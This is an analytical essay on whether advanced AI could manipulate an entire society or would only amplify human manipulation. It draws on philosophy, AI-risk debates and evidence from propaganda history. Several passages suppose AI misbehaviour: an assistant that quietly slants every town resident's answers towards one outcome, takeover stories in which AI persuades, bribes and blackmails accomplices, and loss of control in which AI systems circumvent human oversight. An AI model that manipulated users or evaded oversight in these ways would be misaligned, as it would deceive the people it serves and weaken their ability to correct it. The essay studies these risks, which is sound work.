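# Could advanced AI manipulate a whole society, or would it only amplify human manipulation?

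## The two claims and what each would require

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer people's questions, keep them company and choose which videos they see, all of which influences what people believe and do. Much of that influence is harmless or even helpful, but writers disagree about the rest. Some fear that an advanced AI could steer a whole society by manipulating its members. Others reply that governments, churches, political parties and companies have always manipulated people, that AI is a new tool for doing so, and that the danger comes from whoever uses it.

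The first group fears a monolithic manipulator, meaning a single AI system, or many copies acting as one, that steers a society's beliefs and choices towards its own goal. The claim is strongest when it relies on copying, because a company can run many copies of one AI model at once. Each copy could hold a private conversation, learn what moves the person in it, and push towards the same end as every other copy, which no propagandist's staff has ever been able to do. In a town where nearly everyone consults the same assistant, a shopkeeper might ask it about a loan, a teacher might want help with a lesson, and a councillor might need a summary of a planning dispute. Every answer might lean slightly towards approving a new data centre, though nobody told the assistant to favour one. Each resident would see one useful answer, and only someone who compared the answers would notice the lean.

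The amplification claim is that AI makes manipulation by people and institutions cheaper, faster or stronger but adds no new manipulator. Joseph Jones, who teaches media at West Virginia University, argues for a version of the claim in Scientific American's *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*. He says companies already use AI to work out what will influence each user, and do so for their own gain. The strongest version of the claim is that every AI-made manipulation originates with a person or organisation that wanted the result. Suppose a landlord who wants tenants to vote against rent control used to pay a copywriter for one leaflet, and now has a chatbot write four hundred letters, each fitted to one tenant's circumstances. The landlord is still the manipulator, though the letters may well work better than the leaflet did.

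Hardly anyone disputes that AI can help people manipulate others. The disagreement is over the claim that it would add "no new manipulator". Supporters often defend this claim with the institution comparison, which says that large organisations already exceed any individual's abilities and still cannot control society. The claim holds only if, for every large influence, some person or organisation wants it and can stop it. An AI that steered people towards an end nobody had chosen would refute it.

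The monolithic manipulator is also a less standard figure than it may seem. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' statements into schools of thought. A single "monolithic" superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, appears in the school that expects humanity to lose control, where it launches a sudden hostile takeover. Mass manipulation appears in a different school, which expects AI to replace people in many tasks without overturning civilisation. The monolithic manipulator combines the agent from the first school with the method from the second, so arguments for either school do not automatically apply to it.

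### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion is a neutral term for changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can weigh. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also treat manipulation as a subset of persuasion. They distinguish it from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes the setting in which the person chooses.

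Suppose a woman wants her father to stop driving at night. She can show him his eye test results, which is rational persuasion. She can falsely tell him that his insurance no longer covers night driving, which is deception. Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation. She can also hang the car keys somewhere inconvenient, which is a nudge, or take them away, which is coercion.

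The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three families, all of which face counterexamples. One holds that manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, but the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is going on. Widening this account to cover every non-rational influence would count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation. A second family treats manipulation as trickery. That fits Shakespeare's Iago, who tricks Othello into groundless suspicion, but it does not fit nagging. A third treats it as pressure, which covers nagging but not Iago's trickery. Some philosophers have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. AI researchers also disagree over how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International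 AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks.

Selective presentation of facts is the awkward case at the scale of a society. An assistant could state only accurate facts, chosen so that they all pointed one way. Philosophers could argue over whether that was manipulation, but the society's views would still have shifted. Whether AI could steer a society is therefore a question about persuasion in general. Whether the persuasion is manipulative matters to whether it wrongs people, and perhaps to how they would react if they found out.

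### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) reports that most philosophers who work on manipulation think a manipulator must intend to get the target to do something while showing too little concern for the target as an agent. Software does not obviously intend anything. If it does not, only people can be manipulators on this view, and the amplification claim is true by definition.

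One solution is to use the designer's intention in place of the AI's. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes this approach, and adds that an AI would generally fail criminal law's test of a "guilty mind". The approach is harder to apply when a system does something its designer didn't foresee. In the Cardiff essay's hypothetical example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time. After some training, and without the engineer intending it, the algorithm shows American users of all political views far-right videos urging insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns, because the videos hold the attention of both sympathisers and people who find them repulsive but cannot look away.

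Dropping intention from the definition altogether also causes a problem. The same essay describes Daniel, who is three months sober and feels a strong craving when he sees a stranger resembling the ex-partner he used to drink with. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but has plainly not manipulated him. The essay's solution is to consider why the influence is there. On this account, the algorithm manipulates people, since it shows the videos partly because they keep people watching more than they would rationally have chosen to. The stranger does not manipulate Daniel, because the stranger's face has nothing to do with how Daniel is likely to react to it.

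Others keep the requirement of intention but loosen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the view that machines manipulate only in a looser sense of the word, and the view that a designer's carelessness is enough for manipulation. Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) starts from the victim's side, counting behaviour as manipulated when an injustice explains it, and adds that technology can enable injustice. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss a test for intent that doesn't require a human-like mind. By this test, an AI system aims at an outcome through some action if it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome when it happens, predicts that the action will lead to the outcome, and benefits from the outcome.

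By that test, the imaginary Instagram algorithm plausibly aims at viewing time, but it does not aim at insurrection, which it has no means of recognising. This distinction matters more to the dispute than the choice of word. An uprising that grew out of such a feed would refute the strongest form of the amplification claim, because tracing it back would not lead to a person who had wanted it. It would still be poor evidence for a monolithic manipulator, which must pursue a social outcome and change its methods when they fail. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) includes this middle category, influence with no identifiable human intention behind it, alongside the familiar use of AI by swindlers and propagandists.

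A defender of the amplification claim can reply that people remain responsible even for effects they did not intend, because the company chose viewing time as the target, profits from it and could replace it. This seems right about who is to blame, but it is less reassuring about what will happen, since a company cannot stop an effect it has not noticed.

### Four requirements

A monolithic manipulator would have to meet four conditions:

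1. Its messages change what individual people believe or do, on matters they care about.
2. It has reach: a large enough share of the population receives the messages and attends to them.
3. The effect persists, even when rivals, journalists, friends and other AI systems argue the other way.
4. Its copies share one purpose and keep to it across millions of separate conversations.

Meeting the first condition is not enough to show that AI could manipulate a whole society. A system could persuade nearly everyone who talked to it and still leave the country much as it was, because few people talked to it, because they heard the opposite at work the next morning, or because another copy was persuading their neighbours of something else. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) infers a substantial risk of "societal-level manipulation" from high success rates in altering opinions,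 but that inference leaves out the other three conditions.

All four conditions must hold together, so the claim can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent. In practice they are not independent, because an AI that supplied most of a country's news would gain reach and also crowd out much of the opposition. Strength in one condition can also partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a tiny effect on each person could settle a close vote if it reached everybody.

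For these reasons, failing one condition weakens the claim without always refuting it, and a smaller claim may still hold. Without persistence, AI would not steer a society but would only cause a scare that passes in a month. Without unity of purpose, it would not steer one either, though it may still have a great deal of influence that pushes in several directions at once.

### Weak and strong amplification

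"AI amplifies manipulation" can mean two different things. Weak amplification is the same influence at lower cost. The landlord gets his leaflet for almost nothing and sways as many tenants as before. Strong amplification is influence large enough to change who holds power. People often confuse the two, perhaps because cheaper propaganda sounds like more effective propaganda. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's word "hypersuasion", which *The Ethics of Generative AI* takes up, combines both ideas. It means influence that is irresistible and also cheap to deploy at scale, but a technology could easily make influence cheap without making it irresistible.

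An example with invented numbers shows what it takes to get from one to the other. A party spends $1 million on messages and brings 10,000 extra supporters to the polls. AI then cuts the cost per message to a tenth. If the party spends $100,000 and gets the same 10,000 voters, the amplification is weak. If it still spends $1 million, it might bring out 100,000 and overturn a rival's lead of 60,000. Cheaper writing alone doesn't guarantee that larger result. The extra messages must also reach new people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distributing content often costs more than generating it. Those people must be as easy to bring to the polls as the first 10,000, and the rival party must not buy the same AI.

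Strong amplification requires the first three conditions on the list almost as much as a monolithic manipulator does. A human supplies the purpose and only has to make the copies follow it. So someone can reject the monolithic manipulator entirely and still expect AI to help a faction take over a country. The claim that AI "would only amplify human manipulation" is therefore rather alarming if it means strong amplification, though it is reassuring on the weak reading.

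### Loss of control and concentration of power

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Definitions differ over how final the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared many definitions, found no agreed one, and proposed a scale from easily contained deviations to human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) ties control to setting and achieving goals, and concludes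 that people can lose some of it to AI far below superintelligence.

Loss of control requires different things from the list depending on its form. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates an active form, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from a passive one, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors. The active form seems to need unity of purpose among the copies that take part, but it may need little reach. It needs an effect on individual minds only where a few people, such as the system's operators, stand in the way, and that effect has to last only until nobody can reverse the result. The passive form needs a kind of reach, because AI must be in use nearly everywhere, but it needs no common purpose or campaign of persuasion. *Signals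 in the Noise* (2026) describes how people can gradually lose control in this way, through drift and dependency.

Concentration of power here means that a few people use AI to gain lasting command over a society. Amadori and colleagues describe an extreme version, the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to build superintelligence gains an overwhelming military and economic advantage over all others. The doctrine assumes that this actor keeps the AI under control, so unity of purpose comes from human command. Persistence is essential because that command must outlast its opponents, though force, money or surveillance might secure it where argument could not. Changing minds and reaching the whole population would help the new rulers but would not be necessary. It is uncertain how far they could do without either, as Amadori and colleagues note that even a state that won the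 race to superintelligence might not maintain its internal stability.

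## The argument that AI would do no better than human institutions

The institution comparison turns the record of governments, churches and companies into a prediction about AI. Most writers who use it use only part of the argument. Adam Elkus comes closest to the whole argument in The New Atlantis' *AI Can’t Beat Stupid*, an essay from 2023, though even he does not set it out step by step. Assembled from his essay and several other texts, it goes like this:

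1. Large institutions already pool more intelligence than any single person has.
2. They have strong motives to control what people believe and do.
3. They largely fail.
4. What stops them is not a lack of intelligence.
5. So an AI with more intelligence would meet the same obstacle, and would not control society either.

Elkus's best example is masks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American health agencies, universities and charities had enormous combined expertise and only wanted people to cover their faces with a piece of cloth. He says they failed spectacularly, and he sees no reason why a hostile takeover of humanity should be easier for a superintelligence than persuading people to wear masks was for them.

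The last step of the argument does not follow as it stands. Suppose a health ministry cannot persuade hesitant parents because it cannot afford to send a nurse to talk with each of them for an hour. The ministry does not lack intelligence, but a chatbot that costs pennies an hour might still solve its problem. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* attributes much of AI's power to properties of this sort, such as speed, memory, easy copying and low cost, which amplify ordinary intelligence. The fourth premise therefore has to make a stronger claim than it seems to, namely that institutions fail because they lack something that AI would not supply either.

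### Companies that have not taken over the world

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk (existential risk) case* (2022) contains the best-known version of the comparison between AI and human institutions. Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, first reconstructs the usual case for catastrophe, which is that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, most of those goals will be terrible for people, and the systems will be able to take control of the future. She then rewrites the case with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Companies also pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them goals that match human welfare exactly, and a large company can do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, companies should be about to take control of the future from humans. Hardly anyone believes that, so the reasoning must contain a mistake or leave something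 out.

Showing that an argument proves too much does not show where it goes wrong. Grace suggests that companies may not destroy the world because the humans in them can rein them in, or because companies are not smart enough or not coherent enough. She asks only that people who fear AI say which of these reasons matters and show that it does not also hold for AI. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* also leaves open what distinguishes human organisations from the AI systems that people fear. Overall, Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

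People who cite her comparison as reassurance tend to leave this part out. Companies may be harmless because they are not smart enough, in which case the comparison fails for a more intelligent AI, or because they consist of humans, in which case it does not obviously extend to software. Suppose the board of a supermarket chain decided to turn the country against a party that wants to tax the company. Copywriters, data analysts and store managers would have to do the work, and some of them vote for that party. A few would refuse, and one would probably tell a journalist. The directors might face prosecution, while most of the gains would go to shareholders. An AI system pursuing the same result would not need the cooperation of human staff.

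*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, quotes his view that large organisations are in effect "super-intelligences" that we mostly keep under control. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson asks why the usual ways of controlling organisations should stop working once AI arrives. He admits that they sometimes fail already, citing wars, revolutions, theft and lies.

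Hanson's confidence depends on how he expects the AI industry to develop. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he imagines many suppliers selling systems of similar ability at similar prices, with abilities growing gradually and people dealing with most problems as they appear. In such a market, rivals would be eager to expose a firm whose assistant manipulated its users. He thinks it unlikely that a single small venture would stumble on an innovation so powerful that the venture outgrew the rest of the world combined, a scenario known in slang as "foom". *AI Risk Again* lists what this would require. The venture would have to keep its innovation from everyone else while it grew, and its system would need to be far smarter than others in nearly every important area, have its own plans, and manage enormous problems of internal coordination. A critic, in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*,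 takes the remark about coordination as a prediction that any superintelligence would have the coordination problems of a large firm. Hanson says only that a takeover would require solving the problem, and leaves open whether an AI could.

Hanson and Elkus explain the same record in different ways, and their explanations have different implications for the most important case, an AI with no serious rivals. Hanson argues that organisations stay under control largely because other organisations, customers and courts constrain them. If so, past experience offers little comfort about an AI without rivals. Elkus argues that people are simply too difficult to manage, which would remain an obstacle even for that AI.

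### What an organisation can and cannot outthink

Companies may not be superintelligent at all. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses three categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence thinks much as a person does, but far faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds, and a quality superintelligence has better thoughts than any human could. Companies come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom keeps that label for groups much more powerful than any that exist now.

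Pooling people works well when a job divides into parts but badly when it comes down to one good decision. Boeing can design an airliner, which no engineer could do alone, because the work can be divided. In chess, each move is a single decision, and in 1999 the champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world, whose players voted on their moves over the internet. A company that had to win at chess would hire the best player it could find and play about as well as that player.

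Extra people help little here because the best idea improves only slowly as the number of ideas grows. Suppose a party asks its members for slogans, and the slogans' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 slogans will score about 125, the best of 1,000 about 132, and the best of a million about 149. Somebody at headquarters must also recognise the best slogan, so the result is limited by that person's judgement. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator first took for a mistake, but the move helped it win. A committee of strong human players would very likely have rejected that move.

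AI systems and human organisations also differ in how quickly they can react. Organisations can get through a huge amount of work in a week because thousands of people work in parallel, but they react slowly because decisions have to wait for meetings and lawyers. This slowness is part of what makes them governable, since regulators, who are also slow, can still catch up with a company. An AI system could in principle do as much work as a large organisation and also react in seconds. It is less clear how much that would help a manipulator. The system could answer a damaging news story before the bulletin ended, but voters would still take days or months to hear the answer, talk it over and perhaps change their minds.

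Mathematics is now a direct test of whether AI can outdo a large human collective. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI at thezvi, wrote that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. The world's mathematicians are an excellent example of pooled intelligence. They share results freely and check one another's work, yet they had not solved those problems. Anyone who thinks AI will only match what institutions can already do has to explain why mathematics was an exception.

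This may be because people, unlike theorems, can change in response to an attempt to persuade them and can have rival persuaders on their side. Grace uses the word "headroom" for the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance, and she notes that it varies from task to task. Noughts and crosses, for example, has none. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in general, but she also describes a world in which people turn out not to be manipulable "very far beyond what we have explored", and in which much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance. An AI could therefore be cleverer than every institution on Earth and still gain little extra control over what people think.

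### Why governments are the fairer comparison

Companies are an odd test case because they are not the most powerful organisations people have built. The governments of the United States and China are far stronger than any company and limit what companies may do. No government would let a supermarket chain keep nuclear weapons, and if a company began to look like a rival to the state, the state would probably break it up. Companies may therefore behave well because a stronger power is watching them, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about an agent with no stronger power above it.

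Governments have a much worse record. Some have seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions of people. Several have built nuclear arsenals that came close to being used more than once. The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, cites nuclear weapons as a danger that political institutions and treaties have managed to control. That is true so far, but the close calls suggest that luck was partly responsible.

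A defender of the institution comparison can answer that even the worst governments did not achieve lasting control, since none has ruled the whole world or lasted forever. That is fair, but whether institutions "largely fail" depends on what counts as failure. On the record of governments, the claim is true of the monolithic manipulator's aim, since none has had complete control over people's minds, but it is false of many other aims that are still very harmful. Several governments have imposed their will on a country at a terrible cost, mostly by combining propaganda with force, though how much the propaganda contributed is an empirical question with its own large literature. Stalin's government, for example, never persuaded everyone in the Soviet Union, and it did not need to do so to shoot or starve millions of them.

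Including governments also helps distinguish Hanson's explanation from Elkus's. A one-party state that owns the newspapers and bans the opposition has few domestic rivals. If such states shape opinion much more effectively than governments that face a free press, then rivalry explains much of what Elkus attributes to human awkwardness.

### Friction

Elkus takes the word "friction" from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used it for the many things that get in the way of a plan. Other people are the worst source of it. Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans meet any friction. The AI persuades, bribes and blackmails its way to power through a long chain of accomplices, none of whom gets greedy, misunderstands an instruction or goes on strike.

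Elkus's main historical case is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned it in secret with a small circle and relied on his intelligence services to tell him how Ukrainians would respond. Informants told spies what the spies wanted to hear, the spies did the same for senior officers, and Putin ended up with a badly wrong picture of Ukraine. Elkus also describes Uber and Lyft drivers who colluded against the software that managed them in order to push up fares, and an online economy full of fake users producing fake clicks. A machine that tried to learn about humanity from such data would learn a lot of nonsense, and it would also face opposition from people with machines of their own.

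These examples are a useful corrective to stories in which a clever enough villain cannot lose, but they give less support than they seem to for the claim that institutions do not lack intelligence. Putin failed in large part because he was wrong about Ukraine, and more intelligence, in both the ordinary and the military sense, is supposed to prevent such mistakes. The masks example has the same weakness. Elkus says that a successful policy would have required the ability "to predict and control how the aggregate public will behave", and that policymakers have shown little skill at this throughout history. Prediction is a cognitive skill, so if health officials lacked it, they failed because they lacked a kind of intelligence. Whether an AI could have more of it is still an open question.

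Elkus could answer that no amount of intelligence would be enough, because people notice attempts to predict them and then do something else. He ends with a comic story in which a machine works out how conservatives and liberals will respond to a disease, and each side does the reverse. This may well be right about some behaviour, such as fashion, but other behaviour is predictable enough for supermarkets to plan their deliveries. Elkus also concedes that his objections do not "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios, and argues instead that the scenarios are bad fiction.

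### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society" suggests a more principled reason why intelligence might not help. The knowledge needed to run an economy exists only in scattered pieces. A baker knows that her Saturday customers will accept a more expensive loaf but not a smaller one, and a miller knows that one of his machines is about to break. Neither could write down everything they know of this kind, and much of it would be out of date before any planner read it. Prices still let them coordinate. When the machine breaks, the price of flour rises and the baker uses less of it, without hearing about the machine.

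If Hayek is right, a central planner will fail however intelligent it is, because no one could collect the information it needs. Pierre Lemieux applied this argument to AI on the economics blog EconLog in 2024. He imagined replacing the state with a robot and concluded that even in the best case it could not efficiently coordinate people's actions, except perhaps in a tribal society. Lemieux also relied on a remark by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that current AI was dumber than a cat, which looks dated given AI's work in mathematics in 2026. The argument from Hayek does not depend on that remark.

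The Internet Governance Project reaches a similar view by a different argument. It argues that languages, laws, markets and bureaucracies all control what people do, but they arise from the interaction of many people, so there is no central control for anyone to take over. AI can widen the scope of such systems, but anyone trying to steer them still has imperfect knowledge, interests of their own and political institutions to get through. In the same essay, the Project also insists that software can never act against the purposes people give it. That is a separate and much shakier claim now that OpenAI publishes reports of its own models' misbehaviour, including a new batch in the same October round-up at thezvi.

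The dispersed-knowledge argument is the best support for the institution comparison, because it explains why cleverness would not help, rather than just observing that it hasn't so far. But the argument is about running an economy efficiently. Manipulation takes less knowledge than that, and doing damage takes even less. Someone directing the bread trade would need to know about the Saturday customers and the failing machine, but could make bakers distrust the agriculture minister without knowing most of that.

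AI also makes the knowledge less scattered. If the baker asks an assistant about her prices, and the miller asks the same assistant where to find a spare part, one company's computers now contain both facts. Planning ministries never had citizens who regularly volunteered their concerns in this way. Some knowledge would still be out of reach, because people have habits and skills they never put into words, and they do not know how they would react to a crisis until they are in one. Hayek's argument still applies to this knowledge, and it is hard to say how much of it a manipulator would need.

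### AI as a social technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the picture of AI as an agent that might or might not seize control. They argue that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, are ways for people to use information that other people have gathered. A price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one number, losing most of the detail. A large model similarly condenses an immense body of text and images. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and letter writers.

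On this view, asking whether a language model will take over society is a little like asking whether the price system will. Farrell and colleagues say that models' potential impact is greater when seen this way, so they do not offer the comparison as reassurance. Print played an important part in the French Revolution. Central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables, paid little attention to the housing market, and helped to bring on the 2008 crisis, which nobody wanted. If AI affects society as markets and bureaucracies do, some of its largest effects may also be ones that no user chose. The comparison superficially supports the amplification claim, because a technology's users supply its aims, but the strict version of that claim cannot account for effects that no user chose.

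They also point out that societies adapted to the earlier technologies through long and deliberate effort, which produced libel law, peer review, deposit insurance and election law. We live tolerably well with markets today, but that is not evidence that we would have done so without the effort.

The account's main weakness is that it describes the large models of early 2025 and leaves open what later systems could do. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle form its own picture of the world and set new goals, but say existing systems are very far from doing so. Software has since moved some way in that direction, and RAND counts AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in the millions. The article also compares the models to library catalogues, a comparison that has become harder to sustain now that AI models have solved open problems in mathematics.

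A social technology can also pursue aims. A company is a social technology in the article's sense because it coordinates information among thousands of people, but it also lobbies, advertises and sues. Classing large models with bureaucracies therefore does not settle whether some of them will behave like the more ambitious bureaucracies.

The claim that superintelligence already exists is not enough to settle whether we should worry about it, because people mean different things by it. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that collective human systems have been superintelligent for thousands of years, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous. RAND also describes a superintelligence that is "already here", but it means the mass of AI models and agents now in circulation,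 which together can do things that no single model can. It calls this superintelligence dangerous and poorly governed.

### The dispute in 2026

The comparison resurfaced in 2026, partly because AI companies had become so powerful. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power. Cotra writes that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Eventually every army would depend on it, and a company well ahead of the others would control something governments could not do without. If Cotra is right, the period in which we have kept companies under control, as Grace observed, may be ending. However, Cotra notes that the top few AI companies were within months of one another when she wrote, so for now the industry looks more like the competitive market Hanson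 described.

Mike Brock's *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (September 2026) attacks from the opposite side. It discusses a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that intelligence explains human power over other animals, and that machines more intelligent than us could be very powerful relative to us. Bostrom's example was the gorilla, whose fate now depends on what humans do. Brock objects that the example makes listeners picture helplessness without explaining how it would come about. He argues that someone who fears AI has to say what the machine could accomplish and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it.

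Brock is right that this needs explaining. Grace made a related point in 2022, noting that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but do not rule them. But people who compare AI with corporations have just as much to explain. They picture a large, clumsy organisation that never fully achieves its aims, and they need to say which of its features AI would share. Mowshowitz seems to have thought they had not done this, since he headed part of his October newsletter "Corporations Are Not Superintelligences. Seriously, please, stop."

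### Whether intelligence is the obstacle

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that institutions do not fail for lack of intelligence. Someone can accept that companies are not true superintelligences, and that governments have done terrible things, and still think AI could not steer a society, if the obstacle is one that no amount of intelligence can remove. If more intelligence could remove it, the failures of institutions show only that human-level intelligence was not enough.

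The evidence offered for the premise so far is mostly about individuals. Grace observes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, that elected politicians are only slightly cleverer than the people who elect them, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She rejects the objection that humans are too alike in ability for the differences among them to tell us much, at least for chess, where the gap between the best and worst players is comparable to the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. Her figures show that cleverness alone does not give a person power. They are weaker evidence about an AI system, because a clever person has only one body and one working day, and cannot hold a million conversations at once.

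Better evidence would come from varying skill while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can give people arguments written by weaker and stronger AI models and measure how much the readers' opinions change. If the effect keeps rising with the model's ability, then human persuaders lacked skill, which would count against the premise. If it levels off at about what a good human achieves, the limit is probably the audience. Historians could look for the same pattern among institutions. If the regimes that shaped opinion most were the ones with the fewest competitors and the most police, and the quality of their propagandists made little difference, that would support the premise, although it would also suggest that an AI with a monopoly might do well.

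As a further test, an AI system and a group of experienced officials could each forecast how different parts of the public will respond to a government health campaign before it launches. Elkus's essay suggests that both would do badly. An AI that reliably did much better would have some of the ability he says policymakers have always lacked, though it would still have to find a message that worked.

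The hardest evidence to get is about whether rivals' AI systems would cancel each other out. Grace imagines superb AI prosecutors facing superb AI defence lawyers, with everything ending up as it was. Election campaigns could eventually show whether that happens, since some parties will adopt better systems before others do. If the early adopters lose their advantage as soon as the others catch up, Hanson's confidence in competition will look well founded. The length of the delay would still matter, because catching up later would not reverse an election already lost.

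## How far propaganda, censorship and campaigns have steered societies

The claim that AI would control society no better than institutions do is reassuring only if institutions do it badly. Social scientists have measured how well institutions do it, mostly by finding places where some people received a message and similar people did not. Some messages had no effect that the researchers could detect, while others shifted a national election by several points or drew tens of thousands of people into a genocide.

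### The persuasion rate

A change in votes is a poor guide to how persuasive a message was, because many people never receive it and others already agree with it. Economists correct for both problems with the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, used to compare studies of voters, shoppers and donors:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

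The treatment group, T, had access to the message, and the control group, C, had less access or none. yT and yC are the shares of each group that did what the persuader wanted, and eT and eC are the shares that received the message. y0 is the share that would have done it without any message, so 1 − y0 is the share left to persuade. f is the percentage of those people who changed their behaviour after receiving the message.

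The formula comes from a simple model in which the people who act in each group are those who would have acted anyway, plus a fraction f of those who received the message and would not otherwise have acted. Subtracting the control group's total from the treatment group's removes those who would have acted anyway, and solving for f gives the formula.

Suppose a radio station urges people to vote, and its signal reaches only one of two similar towns. Turnout is 52 per cent in the town with the signal and 50 per cent in the other. In the first town 40 per cent of people listen, in the second nobody does, and half of each town would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then f = 100 × (0.52 − 0.50)/0.4 × 1/0.5, which is 10 per cent. Out of every 100 people in the first town, 50 would have stayed at home, 20 of those 50 heard the station, and two of those 20 voted because of it.

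If everyone in the town had listened and responded at the same rate, turnout would have risen by five points instead of two. Reach can matter as much as persuasiveness. The calculation is optimistic because people who choose to listen may be easier to persuade than people who don't. The rate may also be too high, since *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the standard formula often overstates the share of people whom a message persuaded.

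DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate of partisan news media at roughly 10 to 20 per cent. The raw effects in the underlying studies range from 0.4 to 11.2 points of vote share, mainly because the media reached very different shares of people. Personal contact can do about as well when the aim is only to get people to vote. In an experiment with 29,380 voters in New Haven in 1998, visits from canvassers had a persuasion rate of 15.6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for postcards with the same content. Companies often do worse. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising between markets in the early 1960s, sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so it cut its advertising.

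### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that his party could not have taken power without radio. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tested this claim by comparing places with strong and weak radio signals before and after two abrupt changes in what German radio broadcast. Radio avoided politics until 1929, when the government added political news that favoured the democratic parties and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, took over the stations and filled them with Nazi propaganda.

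Radio in Germany helped whoever controlled it. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930, rather than 18.2 per cent. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, they won 43.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 41 per cent without radio. That is a sizeable effect for five weeks, especially as the broadcasts were aimed at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

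Goebbels was still wrong about how his party took power. The Nazis had won 37.3 per cent of the vote in July 1932, when radio was against them, and Hitler became chancellor through a miscalculated deal among conservative politicians. Even the March 1933 election result was partly due to coercion, since the new government had arrested Communist leaders and its supporters had attacked Social Democrats' meetings.

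Once the Nazi dictatorship was secure, radio propaganda led to more deportations of Jews, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and more anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. These effects were strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues traced as far back as the pogroms of 1348–1350. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and little such history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect.

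Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues instead that persuasive information moves everyone who receives it in the same direction, by about the same amount. The two findings may be compatible, because Adena and colleagues counted what people did, not what they thought. A listener might have learned from the radio mainly that the regime was dangerous, and hidden a neighbour as a result.

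In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority that killed at least half a million people. The radio station RTLM, which some of the extremists had founded, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged its listeners to kill them. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used the country's hills to estimate how much the broadcasts affected the violence. A hill can block the signal to one village but not to the next, and which village loses the signal has little to do with how violent either would otherwise have been.

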